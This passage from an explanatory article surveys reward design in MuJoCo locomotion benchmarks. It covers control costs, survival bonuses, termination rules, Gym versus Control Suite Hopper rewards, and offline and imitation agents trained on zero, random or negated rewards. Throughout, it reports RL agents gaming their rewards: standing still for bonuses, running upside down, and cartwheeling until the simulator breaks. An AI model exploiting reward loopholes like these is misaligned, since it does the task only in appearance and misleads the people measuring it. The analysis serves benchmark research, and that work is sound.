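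An Ant that moves its legs at random earns the same bonus but has a control cost of 1.33 per step. If it doesn't move forward, it loses about 0.33 points on every step that it stays up. Falling early would then improve its return, which is the incentive that the survival bonus was supposed to remove.

Using less torque improves the return even more. If the Ant halves every command, its control cost drops from 1.33 to 0.33 and its net reward rises from −0.33 to +0.67 per step. To gain the same point from movement, it would have to go from no progress to 1 metre per second, which takes coordination it hasn't learned yet. Small changes to the policy are therefore much more likely to increase the return by reducing torque than by making the Ant walk.

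Removing the survival bonus, as Mania and colleagues did, doesn't fix this. The motionless Ant then earns 0 per step and the random one loses 1.33, so the gap between them is the same. This may be why some of the Ants that Pagliuca and colleagues trained in PyBullet stayed still even without a bonus. But those Ants had a different reward and no control cost at that point, so there must also have been another cause.

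The size of the control penalty depends on how an algorithm explores. A policy that draws its torques from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, clipped to the permitted range, loses about 2.1 points per step to the control cost. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it loses 0.04. Some of the early improvement on an Ant learning curve could come from a policy reducing its noise before the robot has learned anything about walking.

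Algorithms do get past this stage, as SAC did in the comparison by Mania and colleagues, where it scored about 2,500 on Ant, too high for an agent lying still. We can see from the arithmetic why an agent would be drawn to lying still, but not how many runs get stuck doing so. Training the same algorithm with control weights of 0, 0.05 and 0.5, and measuring how far the agent travels, would show how often this happens.

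The Farama Foundation, which maintains these environments, advises users who load a different robot to start with a control weight of 0 and increase it as needed, so it doesn't treat 0.5 as a natural value. Its examples, both in the Ant environment, use 0.001 for the four-legged ANYmal B and 0.05 for the smaller Go1. Other robots' motors may take commands on a different scale, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the advice implies that effort should count only after the robot has learned to move.

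### The HalfCheetah that runs on its back

HalfCheetah has no survival bonus, so the agent gets no reward for standing still. Its episodes never end early, even if the agent falls, so the agent also has no incentive to stay upright.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes a HalfCheetah that ran on its back. The agent gets a reward for moving a point on its body to the right, and the reward is the same when the body is upside down.

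*Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) reports that HalfCheetah tended to turn upside down as its speed increased. The paper used MPPI, a planner that samples many possible action sequences and favours the ones with the best predicted outcome, so flipping over also happens without a trained neural-network policy. The paper gave the body's inclination more weight in the reward and ended a run once the body tilted more than 90 degrees in either direction. According to the paper, these changes enabled MPPI to solve the task.

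Neither a higher control cost nor a survival bonus would have discouraged flipping by itself. A higher control cost penalizes all movement more, upside down or not, and a survival bonus makes no difference if the episode can't end early. The environment lacks a rule about orientation like the one in Walker2d, which ends the episode when the torso tilts by more than 57 degrees. With such a rule, even the plain forward reward would discourage flipping, since a robot that flips would lose all the reward it could still have earned.

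### Cartwheels at 50 metres per second

Searching harder for high returns produced a stranger gait. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) studied how much PETS, an existing algorithm, could improve if a computer chose its settings. PETS trains several neural networks to predict how the robot will move, then uses their predictions to plan the robot's actions. On HalfCheetah, it trained for 300 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

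One of the tuning methods, population-based training, trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, and slightly changes the copies' settings. The top five HalfCheetah agents reached returns of around 50,000, and the best tuned settings beat the hand-tuned ones by a factor of about ten.

These agents had learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel and to chain cartwheels together, gaining speed with each one until the simulation became unstable. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe this behavior in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account by four of the paper's authors. They quote a warning of the kind MuJoCo logged, which reports instability 40 seconds into an episode.

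At 20 points per metre, a return of 50,000 means the robot covered 2.5 kilometres in 50 seconds, an average of 180 kilometres per hour. The control cost can lower such a score by at most 600 points, or about 1%.

The agents that ran normally scored far less than those that cartwheeled. One version of the tuning method returned an agent to an earlier checkpoint when its performance dropped sharply. This stopped the robots from stumbling, so they never discovered the cartwheel, and the whole population learned a fast run. When this version tuned the planner's settings, most agents finished with returns of around 10,000. A researcher who picked the version with the highest return would have rejected the one that reliably taught the robot to run.

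A larger control cost would have been a poor remedy. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 points adds 40 points per step, while the control cost at full torque is only 0.6. The weight would have to be at least 67 times as large to cancel the gain, and a robot running normally at full torque would then lose 40 points per step while earning 10. A contact cost wouldn't have been enough either, since even Humanoid's is capped at 10 points per step.

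Termination rules would have worked better. A tilt limit would have ended the episode during the first cartwheel. A rule that ends the episode when state values go out of bounds, which Hopper also has, might have caught the most extreme speeds, but probably not the cartwheels that led up to them.

Zhang and colleagues describe the simulator failure as a bug that their algorithm discovered. The tenfold gain shows that tuning can greatly increase the return, but not that a tuned agent runs ten times better. On Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, tuning increased the return by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

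*Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, a later Interconnects essay by one of the researchers, describes such failures by treating anything the reward leaves out as having a weight of zero. In HalfCheetah, the reward leaves out which way up the robot is and how hard it hits the ground. It does penalize effort, but the weight is so small that a fast gait loses little reward.

### Policies that use only full torque

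Many benchmark tasks can be solved using only violent movements, even though the control cost is meant to discourage them. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) replaced the usual policy, which can choose any torque within the range, with one that could only apply full torque forwards or backwards at each motor. Engineers call this bang-bang control.

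They tested it with four algorithms, including PPO and SAC, on the DeepMind Control Suite, whose rewards differ from Gym's. Most of the tasks, such as making a cheetah or a four-legged robot run, have no action cost. The restricted policies generally performed as well as the ordinary ones. The ordinary policies also used extreme torques much of the time, especially on the walker and the four-legged robot, even though they could output smaller ones.

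Optimal control theory predicts this. Suppose that one more unit of torque at this moment would add k points to future reward, and that the control cost has weight w. The best torque a is then the one that maximises

k·a − w·a²

Without a control cost, the expression is linear in torque, so the best choice is always one end of the range. With a control cost, the best torque is k/(2w), unless that exceeds the maximum, when full torque is still best. Seyde and colleagues derive the general result in continuous time for robots whose acceleration depends linearly on torque.

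With Gym's weights, the same formula makes full torque the best choice in Hopper and Walker2d whenever an extra unit of torque is worth more than 0.002 points. The cut-off is 0.2 points in HalfCheetah and 1 point in Ant. Bang-bang policies should therefore do well on Gym's Hopper and badly on its Ant, where they would lose 4,000 points per episode in control cost whatever they did. Seyde and colleagues didn't test Gym's robots, so this is a prediction.

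Their experiments with action penalties support the general idea. In a pendulum swing-up task without an action cost, both kinds of policy succeeded, and the bang-bang policy learned faster. With a quadratic cost, the ordinary policy earned more reward because it could use smaller actions once the pendulum was balanced.

The penalties could also stop a robot from learning. Seyde and colleagues changed three tasks, including walking with the walker and running with the four-legged robot, so that the robot received no reward until it found a rewarding behaviour. When they added an action cost, the ordinary policies learned to save effort instead of exploring, and their returns ended at zero. Bang-bang policies solved the same tasks because they always act at full strength and so couldn't lower the cost by using less effort.

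This resembles the calculation for Ant, except that Ant's forward reward is dense, so even a small movement earns something immediately. Seyde and colleagues found that all the policies did about equally well on the dense versions of their tasks, which had no added action cost. The sparse results show that an effort penalty can block learning, but they probably overstate how often this would happen in Ant.

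In a final test, Seyde and colleagues added two penalties to the normal rewards of the walker and the four-legged robot, one for large actions and one for abrupt changes in action from one time step to the next. The movements became gentler and smoother, but the gaits were only slightly more robust to problems such as delayed or noisy sensor readings, and the four-legged robot scored lower on the original reward.

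A high return on a task without an action cost doesn't show how much effort the robot used. Adding a cost makes the return depend on effort, but a lower return could then mean that the robot was slower or that it used more effort. Seyde and colleagues conclude that return alone isn't enough to compare algorithms, partly because extreme torques can damage real machines.

### Is effort part of the task?

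The control cost can be read as part of the robot's task. A robot that walks efficiently is more useful than one that thrashes to reach the same speed, so a good score should reflect both speed and efficiency. On this reading, the 4,000 points that Ant can lose are a legitimate part of its result.

The current coefficients make it hard to defend the control cost as a way to reward efficiency. The coefficient in Ant is 500 times the one in Hopper, and the documentation doesn't explain why efficiency should matter so much more for a four-legged robot. The sum of squared commands is also a crude measure of energy because it ignores how fast the joints move. The full penalty applies even when a motor is only holding a pose and doing no mechanical work.

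The cost can also be read as a learning aid that steers training away from violent movements that might work only in a simulator. The Farama Foundation's advice to begin with a weight of 0 fits this view. If that is its purpose, the cost doesn't belong in the published score, just as Reda and colleagues left out the survival bonus when they tested their walkers.

Researchers who care about efficiency don't have to choose a single control cost weight in advance. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Hopper*, *MO-Walker2D* and *MO-HalfCheetah* pages describe versions of the environments that return speed and control cost as separate numbers. The standard weights, 0.001 for Hopper and Walker2d and 0.1 for HalfCheetah, are one way to combine them. A researcher can compare policies at several weights and see whether the faster ones also have higher control costs.

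Recent work on humanoid robots, including FastTD3 and PhySA, treats smoothness as a goal of its own, with mixed results.

Researchers still try to maximise return on the older benchmarks. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) covers automated searches for better programs and machine-learning set-ups. One of these searches raised SAC's return on HalfCheetah from 3,512 to 7,622. The largest improvement came from a bigger network, and the next largest from more exploration early in training and a wider spread of actions. If the episodes had the usual length and reward weights, the final policy averaged between 7.6 and 8.2 metres per second, depending on how much torque it used. HalfCheetah's return is therefore a good measure of speed, but you would have to watch the robot to know whether it was running, rolling or sliding on its back.

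## Two Hoppers with different rewards

Gym and PyBullet add their reward terms, so a robot can make up for a lack of speed by collecting a survival bonus. The DeepMind Control Suite, which Tassa and colleagues introduced in 2018, has its own Hopper, whose reward multiplies a standing term by a speed term, so a robot that gets zero on either earns nothing.

### Multiplying instead of adding

All but one of the suite's groups of tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Episodes last 1,000 steps, even if the agent falls, so the highest possible return is 1,000. In *dm_control*, a paper on the software behind the suite, Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) say that a score of 1,000 is not usually achievable, but that a score below 800 is sub-optimal.

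A function called `tolerance` converts each measurement, such as height or speed, into a number between 0 and 1. It returns 1 if the measurement is inside a target range. Outside the range, the value declines over a margin the programmer chooses, or drops straight to 0 if the margin is zero. The product of two such numbers also lies between 0 and 1.

For the task of hopping forward, the reward is

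reward = standing × hopping

The standing term is 1 if the torso is at least 0.6 metres high and 0 otherwise. The hopping term is 1 at forward speeds of 2 metres per second or more, and smaller at lower speeds. Both thresholds appear in ManiSkill's adaptation of DeepMind's code, *mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.hopper*. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) gives a similar product for its own Hopper, with a height threshold of 0.7 metres.

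The following examples assume that the hopping term rises linearly from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 2 metres per second. They use undiscounted returns and ignore Gym's control cost, which is negligible for Hopper.

A Hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps earns 1 + 0 = 1 point per step in Gym, for a return of 1,000, but 1 × 0 = 0 points per step in the Control Suite, for a return of 0.

Now suppose the Hopper instead moves forward at 1 metre per second for 100 steps, then falls over and never gets up. In Gym it earns 2 points per step until the fall, for a return of 200, which is 800 less than it would have earned by standing still. In the Control Suite it earns 0.5 points per step until the fall, for a return of 50, which is 50 more than it would have earned by standing still.

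The two scores also diverge at higher speeds:

| Behaviour for 1,000 steps | Gym | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| stands still | 1,000 | 0 |
| moves at 1 m/s | 2,000 | 500 |
| moves at 2 m/s | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| moves at 3 m/s | 4,000 | 1,000 |

Multiplication removes the reward for standing still only if the speed term is 0 at a standstill. If that term were 0.1 instead, a motionless Hopper would still earn 100 points per episode.

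A port can also lose this property. MotrixLab's *Single-Leg Hopping Robot* describes its Hopper as a classic dm-control task and calls the environment `dm-hopper-hop`, but its total reward is the sum of five terms, for standing, hopping speed, leg motion, knee extension and foot contact. A Hopper that stands still there would presumably collect the standing term.

### Four algorithms on three Hoppers

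Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested whether algorithms that work on Gym's Hopper also work on the Control Suite's. They chose four that had originally been tested on Gym:

- SAC learns only from steps the robot has actually taken.
- MBPO (model-based policy optimization) also trains neural networks to predict the next state and reward. It then trains SAC on a mixture of real and predicted steps.
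- ALM (aligned latent models) compresses the robot's readings into a shorter description, and learns both to predict and to act using that description.
- DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need") ignores the environment's reward and tries to learn many different behaviours.

They ran the three reward-based algorithms on Gym's Hopper, on Gym's Hopper without termination, and on the Control Suite's Hopper, using 30 seeds.

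| Algorithm | Gym | Gym without termination | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | solved the task | similar return | struggled |
| MBPO | as good as SAC or better | struggled | earned nothing |
| ALM | as good as SAC or better | similar return | earned nothing |

Someone choosing an algorithm from the Gym results alone might pick MBPO or ALM, but from the Control Suite results alone they would pick SAC. Each algorithm used the same settings throughout, and moderate tuning didn't make MBPO or ALM perform well on the Control Suite.

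Like SAC, some recent algorithms struggle on this Hopper, reaching at most about 500 points according to Voelcker and colleagues. With the linear speed term, that score could mean hopping at 1 metre per second for the whole episode, or at 2 metres per second for half of it. It is well inside the range that Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues call sub-optimal.

### Why the comparison can't isolate the reward

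In the Control Suite, a fall doesn't end the episode. This can't by itself explain why ALM earned nothing there, because ALM did about as well on Gym's Hopper without termination as with it. It remains a plausible explanation for MBPO's gap, because MBPO performed poorly when the researchers removed termination.

Without termination, the survival bonus also discourages falling less, so even this variant changes the robot's incentives as well as the episode length.

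The two suites differ in many other ways. The Control Suite's Hopper has an extra link in its torso and an extra motorised joint, and its policy receives different observations. In ManiSkill's adaptation, the robot starts each episode at a random angle with its joints in random positions, so it may have to get up before it can hop, whereas Gymnasium's Hopper starts upright.

*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) lists further differences. Gym's Hopper has more joint damping and more armature, the rotational inertia that motors add. Gym also uses shorter time steps and a more accurate method of calculating the robot's motion.

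Any of these could make the Control Suite's Hopper harder to learn. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train Gym's Hopper with the Control Suite's product reward, and the Control Suite's Hopper with Gym's summed reward, with everything else unchanged. Neither paper reports that experiment.

Voelcker and colleagues don't need to isolate the effect of the reward for their main argument. They say that if both environments represent the same robot and objective, an algorithm that does well on one should also do well on the other, and differences in observations and actions shouldn't matter much. If the tasks are instead considered different because one Hopper starts upright and the other may start on the ground, then a result on one of them doesn't support a general claim about hopping.

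### Skills that became poses

DIAYN's results changed too, although DIAYN never uses the environment's reward. It gives the policy a number that stands for a skill and trains a second network to predict that number from the robot's states. The policy gets a higher reward when the prediction is right, so it learns to behave differently for each number.

In the original work on Gym's Hopper, the robot learned a variety of dynamic movements. Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Control Suite's Hopper with 20 skills. In almost all the skills they show, the robot moved into a pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and then held it.

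Voelcker and colleagues attribute this to the missing termination rule. The second network can easily tell different static poses apart, so these poses satisfy DIAYN's objective. In Gym, many of them would count as falls and end the episode.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The pictures show eight skills from a single run, and the paper doesn't report DIAYN on Gym's Hopper without termination, so the different body or starting pose may have contributed. The different forms of reward can't have contributed, because DIAYN uses neither. DIAYN's discovery of useful movements therefore seems to depend on the termination rule, which the environment's designers added for another purpose.

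### What a bounded reward costs

The Control Suite's Hopper task doesn't reward standing still, but it gives an untrained robot less to learn from. The robot earns 0 on the ground whatever it does, and still earns 0 if it gets up but doesn't move forward. It has to do both before the reward changes, which makes the useful behaviour harder to find by random exploration.

The lack of termination probably makes this worse, because the robot can spend most of an episode on the ground receiving zero reward. Voelcker and colleagues describe the reward as effectively sparser than Gym's for this reason. Sun and colleagues' TD3 agents also failed to learn when their episodes continued after a fall, even with a reward for forward speed.

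A return of 0 also doesn't show partial progress, because a Hopper that balances perfectly could get the same return as one that never stands up. In Gym, their returns would be very different.

The reward stops increasing at 2 metres per second, so two algorithms that both reach that speed get the same score, even if one could go much faster. Easy tasks may therefore stop distinguishing between good algorithms. *V-Simba* (2026), which studies control from camera images, still calls the suite a standard benchmark, but excludes the easy tasks because of their low difficulty and tests only 18 medium and hard ones.

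The upper limit does, however, remove the incentive to reach absurd speeds. *Nested Mixture of Experts* applies the same idea to HalfCheetah. Its reward multiplies a speed term, which reaches 1 at 10 metres per second, by an orientation term, which is 0 if the body tilts by more than 0.35 radians (20°). Running upside down would earn nothing. A cartwheel at 50 metres per second would earn less than an ordinary run at 10, because the robot would spend much of each turn tilted too far.

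The lower limit of 0 creates a different loophole. A Hopper loses points for moving backwards in Gym, but in the Control Suite it earns 0 and keeps the points it already has. In principle, it could move forward at 2 metres per second for half of its steps and backward at the same speed for the other half, and it would score 500 but end where it started. Neither comparison of the suites reports a Hopper doing this, but the possibility means that the bounded score doesn't measure distance either.

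### Do the rankings still differ?

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (ICML 2025) found that the disagreement extends beyond Hopper. They compared SAC with MBPO on six Gym tasks and 15 Control Suite tasks, using six seeds per task. MBPO matched or beat SAC on every Gym task, but with the same settings it failed to improve on a random policy in six of the Control Suite tasks. ALM also failed on a set of six Control Suite tasks, although it learned them well when they stopped training it on predicted steps.

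They conclude that predicted steps made learning less efficient on all 15 Control Suite tasks. This claim is stronger than their description of the results, which includes tasks where MBPO learned as efficiently as SAC.

One of the tasks MBPO failed in Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's experiments was `hopper-stand`, in which the robot only has to stand upright. Its reward doesn't depend on forward speed, so multiplying by a speed term can't be the only reason MBPO fails on the Control Suite's Hopper. They tried 93 combinations of settings on this task, with three seeds each. The best run briefly reached a return of 93 and then collapsed, while SAC averaged 300 after the same 50,000 steps.

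They also measured how well MBPO's networks predicted the next observation and reward:

error = size of the difference between prediction and truth ÷ size of the truth × 100%

The error settled below 25% on all six Gym tasks but above 100% on the Control Suite's Hopper tasks. A network that always predicted zero would have an error of exactly 100%, so the predictions on those Hopper tasks were less accurate than predicting zero every time.

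Bad predictions were only part of the problem. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the networks with the simulator itself, which predicts each step perfectly, MBPO did better but still didn't match SAC on Hopper. They conclude that no single difference between the suites explains the gap. Results on Humanoid and Walker support this conclusion. Both MBPO and ALM learned Gym's Humanoid but failed completely on the Control Suite's. On Walker, MBPO did fairly well in both suites, while ALM succeeded only in Gym.

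Some algorithms that learn a model of their environment avoid these failures. Voelcker and colleagues note that TD-MPC2, one such algorithm, performs strongly on the Control Suite's Hopper. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil say that DreamerV3, another, performs strongly across the suite, although DreamerV3's designers didn't test it on Gym.

*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) aims to diagnose and fix MBPO's failures. If a repaired version beat SAC on both suites, the current disagreement would reflect a flaw in MBPO more than a lasting difference between the benchmarks.

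The 2025 comparison shows that algorithms can still rank differently across the suites, at least when MBPO or ALM is included. It gives much less reason to expect a different order for two algorithms that learn only from real steps, such as SAC and TD3.

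## Agents that score well when the reward is replaced by a constant or by noise

DIAYN learned useful movements on Gym's Hopper without using the reward, apparently because a fall ended the episode. The same rule can help algorithms score well even when they train on a wrong reward. If Hopper's whole reward is replaced with a constant c for every step, an agent that stays up for T steps has a return of c × T. The best policy stays up as long as it can if c is positive and falls at once if c is negative, whatever the size of c. On HalfCheetah, episodes never end early, so every policy gets the same return and the agent learns nothing from the constant.

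Under the real reward, a robot that had learned only to stay upright would earn the return for standing still. That return is 32% of the threshold Mania and colleagues used for Hopper and 95% of the threshold Rajeswaran and colleagues used for Humanoid.

This is a particular problem for research on imitation learning and reward learning, where an algorithm must infer the task from an expert's movements or a person's preferences. Researchers often test such algorithms by hiding a standard benchmark's reward during training and then using it to score the result. They take a high score as evidence that the algorithm inferred the task, but it may have inferred only whether a constant reward at each step should be positive or negative.

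### Imitation rewards with a built-in sign

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found this problem in a popular family of imitation methods. The best known is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a network called the discriminator to estimate the probability D that a step came from the expert and not from the policy in training. The policy earns more reward the more its steps look like the expert's.

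Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward, and each has its own bias about whether an episode should continue:

| Reward | Possible values | Value at D = 0.5 | Effect when a fall ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), common in GAIL | never negative | 0.69 | favours staying up |
| log D, a GAIL variant | never positive | −0.69 | favours falling early |
| log D − log(1 − D), used in AIRL, a related method | either sign | 0 | favours falling early at the start of training |

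The reward from the last formula starts out negative because the discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained robot from an expert. At D = 0.1, for example, the reward is −2.2 per step, so the robot gets a higher return by ending the episode than by imitating the expert imperfectly.

A reward that is never negative suits Hopper but causes problems in tasks that the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A perfectly trained discriminator gives D = 0.5 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With the reward −log(1 − D) and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 1.78. The detour has a return of 2.44 because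 the policy is rewarded twice for the step from 1 to 2 and is not penalized for going back.

### A third of the expert's score with no expert

To measure how much the reward's sign alone contributes, Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator so that it output 0.5 for every input. Every step then earned the same positive reward, and the agent saw no demonstrations. The agent still reached a return of about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's.

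The paper doesn't describe how this Hopper moved. But its return of 1,000 is what a Hopper gets for standing still, and a constant reward doesn't favor moving forward, so it had most likely learned to balance. In that case, it reached "a third of expert performance" without hopping.

The agent also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded state. But Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every 20th step of the demonstrations to make the problem harder, as Ho and Ermon had done, and they note that cloning competes well with GAIL when it gets the full recordings.

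### A learned reward for having fallen

The bias comes from a hidden assumption about what happens after an episode ends. A robot that has fallen is modeled as entering an absorbing state, which it never leaves, and most algorithms assign that state a reward of 0. Ending the episode is therefore better than continuing if the rewards for continuing are negative, and worse if they are positive.

Kostrikov and colleagues therefore have the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state too. They add a number to the robot's readings that is 1 after termination and 0 otherwise, and they add the absorbing state to the recorded steps of both expert and policy. The value of the final step T becomes

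reward at step T + γ × (reward for the absorbing state) / (1 − γ)

With the correction, a discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere gives 0.69 per step to upright and fallen robots alike. At γ = 0.99 both are worth about 69 points, so the constant no longer teaches Hopper to balance. Once training starts, the discriminator can learn that a good hopper rarely reaches the absorbing state and give it a low reward. (Calculating the formula directly made training much less stable, so the algorithm learns these values step by step.)

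The correction also helped in the opposite kind of task, where a simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. With the positive reward and no correction, the agent completely failed to imitate 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected algorithm learned quickly.

Even with this correction, Hopper isn't a clean test of imitation. The maintainers of the open-source library imitation, which implements these algorithms, point out that the correction only lets every algorithm exploit the termination rule equally well. Somebody who knew the task wrote that rule, and an algorithm can still learn from it that falling is bad. They say an algorithm can solve CartPole and MountainCar, two common small benchmarks, by learning one bit, the sign of the reward.

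### Zero, random and negated rewards on recorded data

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that some algorithms that learn from recorded data do well even when the Hopper reward is negated. An agent that trains by trial and error needs at least a reward with the right sign. With the negated Hopper reward, it would lose points on nearly every upright step and learn to fall.

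In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded steps, without interacting with the environment. Li and colleagues used D4RL, a standard collection of such recordings. For each robot, it includes data from an untrained policy ("random"), a partly trained one ("medium"), the whole training history of a medium policy ("medium-replay"), an expert, and a mixture of medium and expert. Li and colleagues replaced every recorded reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They then trained policies on the altered data and scored them with the true reward.

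These results are for ATAC, an offline algorithm, and are averaged over ten seeds. On D4RL's scale, 0 is roughly the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert.

| Robot and data | Recorded data | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
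| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.8 | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Walker2d, random | 0.0 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 82.7 | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
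| Walker2d, expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah, random | −0.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 27.2 | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

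The expert rows are the least surprising, since copying an expert needs no reward. The medium Hopper row is the most striking, because agents trained with any of the three wrong rewards scored higher than those trained with the true reward. They also beat cloning by about 40 points, so the algorithm did more than copy.

### Pessimism and recordings that stop at a fall

Li and colleagues attribute this to two conditions that must occur together, the first of which is pessimism. An offline algorithm can't check what happens after an action that is missing from its data, so many offline algorithms assume the worst. With the settings used for ATAC, the estimated value of an action can fall to −200 at γ = 0.99 even if every recorded reward is zero. With negated rewards it can fall further, to as low as twice the discounted return from receiving the worst recorded reward forever. A policy can avoid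 these low estimates by staying in situations that the data covers.

They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

maximise the recorded (possibly wrong) reward, subject to never leaving the recorded states and actions

"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" calls the constraint to stay within the data a survival instinct. Unlike behavior cloning, the constraint accounts for long-term consequences, since an action that appears in the data may still lead, 50 steps later, to a state that doesn't.

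The result also depends on the training data. Recordings of Hopper and Walker2d stop when the robot falls, so the long ones mostly show good movement. In the medium Hopper data, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. The only recorded episodes that last 1,000 steps show the robot hopping well, so a policy trained to stay close to the data ends up hopping.

The medium-replay data shows what happens when there are several ways to survive. These are the results for PSPI, another pessimistic algorithm, on Hopper:

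| Reward in training | Score | Mean episode length |
|---|---|---|
| true | 101.4 | 1,000 |
| zero | 32.4 | 1,000 |
| random | 46.9 | 996 |
| negated | 31.0 | 1,000 |

All four groups of Hoppers stayed upright for nearly the whole episode, but only the first moved like an expert. A motionless Hopper should score a little over 30 on this scale, because it earns 1,000 points, about a third of an expert's return. Hoppers trained on the negated reward scored 31.0, with a standard error of 0.0 over ten seeds, which is hard to explain unless they stood still. Standing still also fits their training reward, which penalised forward speed.

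The 94.0 on the medium data, however, is about three times the score for standing still. That is roughly 3,000 points, and a Hopper has to travel about 16 metres to earn them. The incentive to survive alone led agents to stand when trained on one dataset and hop when trained on the other, because the robots recorded in the two datasets had behaved differently.

### How much comes from the termination rule

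HalfCheetah is the natural control because all its recordings last 1,000 steps. On the medium data, ATAC scored between 41 and 43 with wrong rewards, about the same as behaviour cloning. On the medium-expert data, wrong rewards cut ATAC's score from 91.5 to below 47. HalfCheetah has no termination rule to remove bad movement, so staying within the data doesn't favour the expert half over the medium half.

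One exception is CQL, a widely used offline algorithm, which scored 81.2 on the HalfCheetah medium-expert data with zero rewards and 75.2 with the true rewards. Early termination can't explain this result, so CQL presumably gained little from the true reward there.

On Hopper and Walker2d, a complication makes the comparison with the true reward less direct. For the wrong-reward runs, Li and colleagues deleted the step on which the robot fell. Otherwise the data would contain the fallen state, and a policy could stay within the data by falling. The true-reward runs in the table above kept those steps. To separate the two changes, they also trained with the true reward and the falls deleted:

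| Algorithm and data | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero reward, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, Hopper random | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 |
| ATAC, Hopper medium | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| ATAC, Walker2d medium | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| CQL, Hopper medium | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| CQL, Walker2d medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| IQL, Walker2d medium | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the reward. On the random Hopper data, most of the apparent advantage of a zero reward over the true one came from deleting the falls. On Walker2d, CQL failed without the correct reward, but it failed just as badly with the correct reward once the falls were deleted, so the first failure is not evidence that CQL needs the correct reward. Li and colleagues suggest that its value estimates become unstable without any terminal steps.

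The termination rule shapes the data, but an algorithm benefits only if it is also pessimistic in the right way. ATAC and PSPI usually met this condition, and IQL, another popular offline algorithm, met it on some datasets.

For all of these scores, Li and colleagues tuned how pessimistic each algorithm was, separately for each dataset and wrong reward, and picked the setting with the best true score. They tried at most four combinations and then used fresh seeds, so the tuning helped only a little, but someone without the true reward couldn't have done it.

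Their practical proposal is to run the wrong rewards as a control and report how much they achieve:

estimated bias = best possible score ÷ (best possible score − worst score among the zero, random and negated rewards)

The bias is infinite if agents trained on the wrong rewards reach the best possible score. With 100 as the best possible score, ATAC's results give a bias of about 12 for the medium Hopper data and 1.7 for the medium HalfCheetah data. A score of 90 on the medium Hopper data is very little evidence that an algorithm can use a reward.

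### Which recordings can test a learned reward

Researchers studying human preferences had already raised the same doubt. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reported that agents trained with zero or constant rewards often did as well on offline benchmarks as agents trained with the true rewards. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) used this result to choose tasks in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They wanted to learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of recorded movements, so they needed tasks where a good learned reward would make a difference.

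They trained AWR, an offline algorithm, with the true reward, with zeros, and with a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. They then calculated how much of the true reward's benefit disappeared:

degradation = (true − best of constant, zero and random policy) ÷ (true − worst of the three)

If one of the trivial baselines does better than the true reward, the degradation is 0. Shin and colleagues kept tasks with a degradation of about 20% or more. These are the average returns over three seeds:

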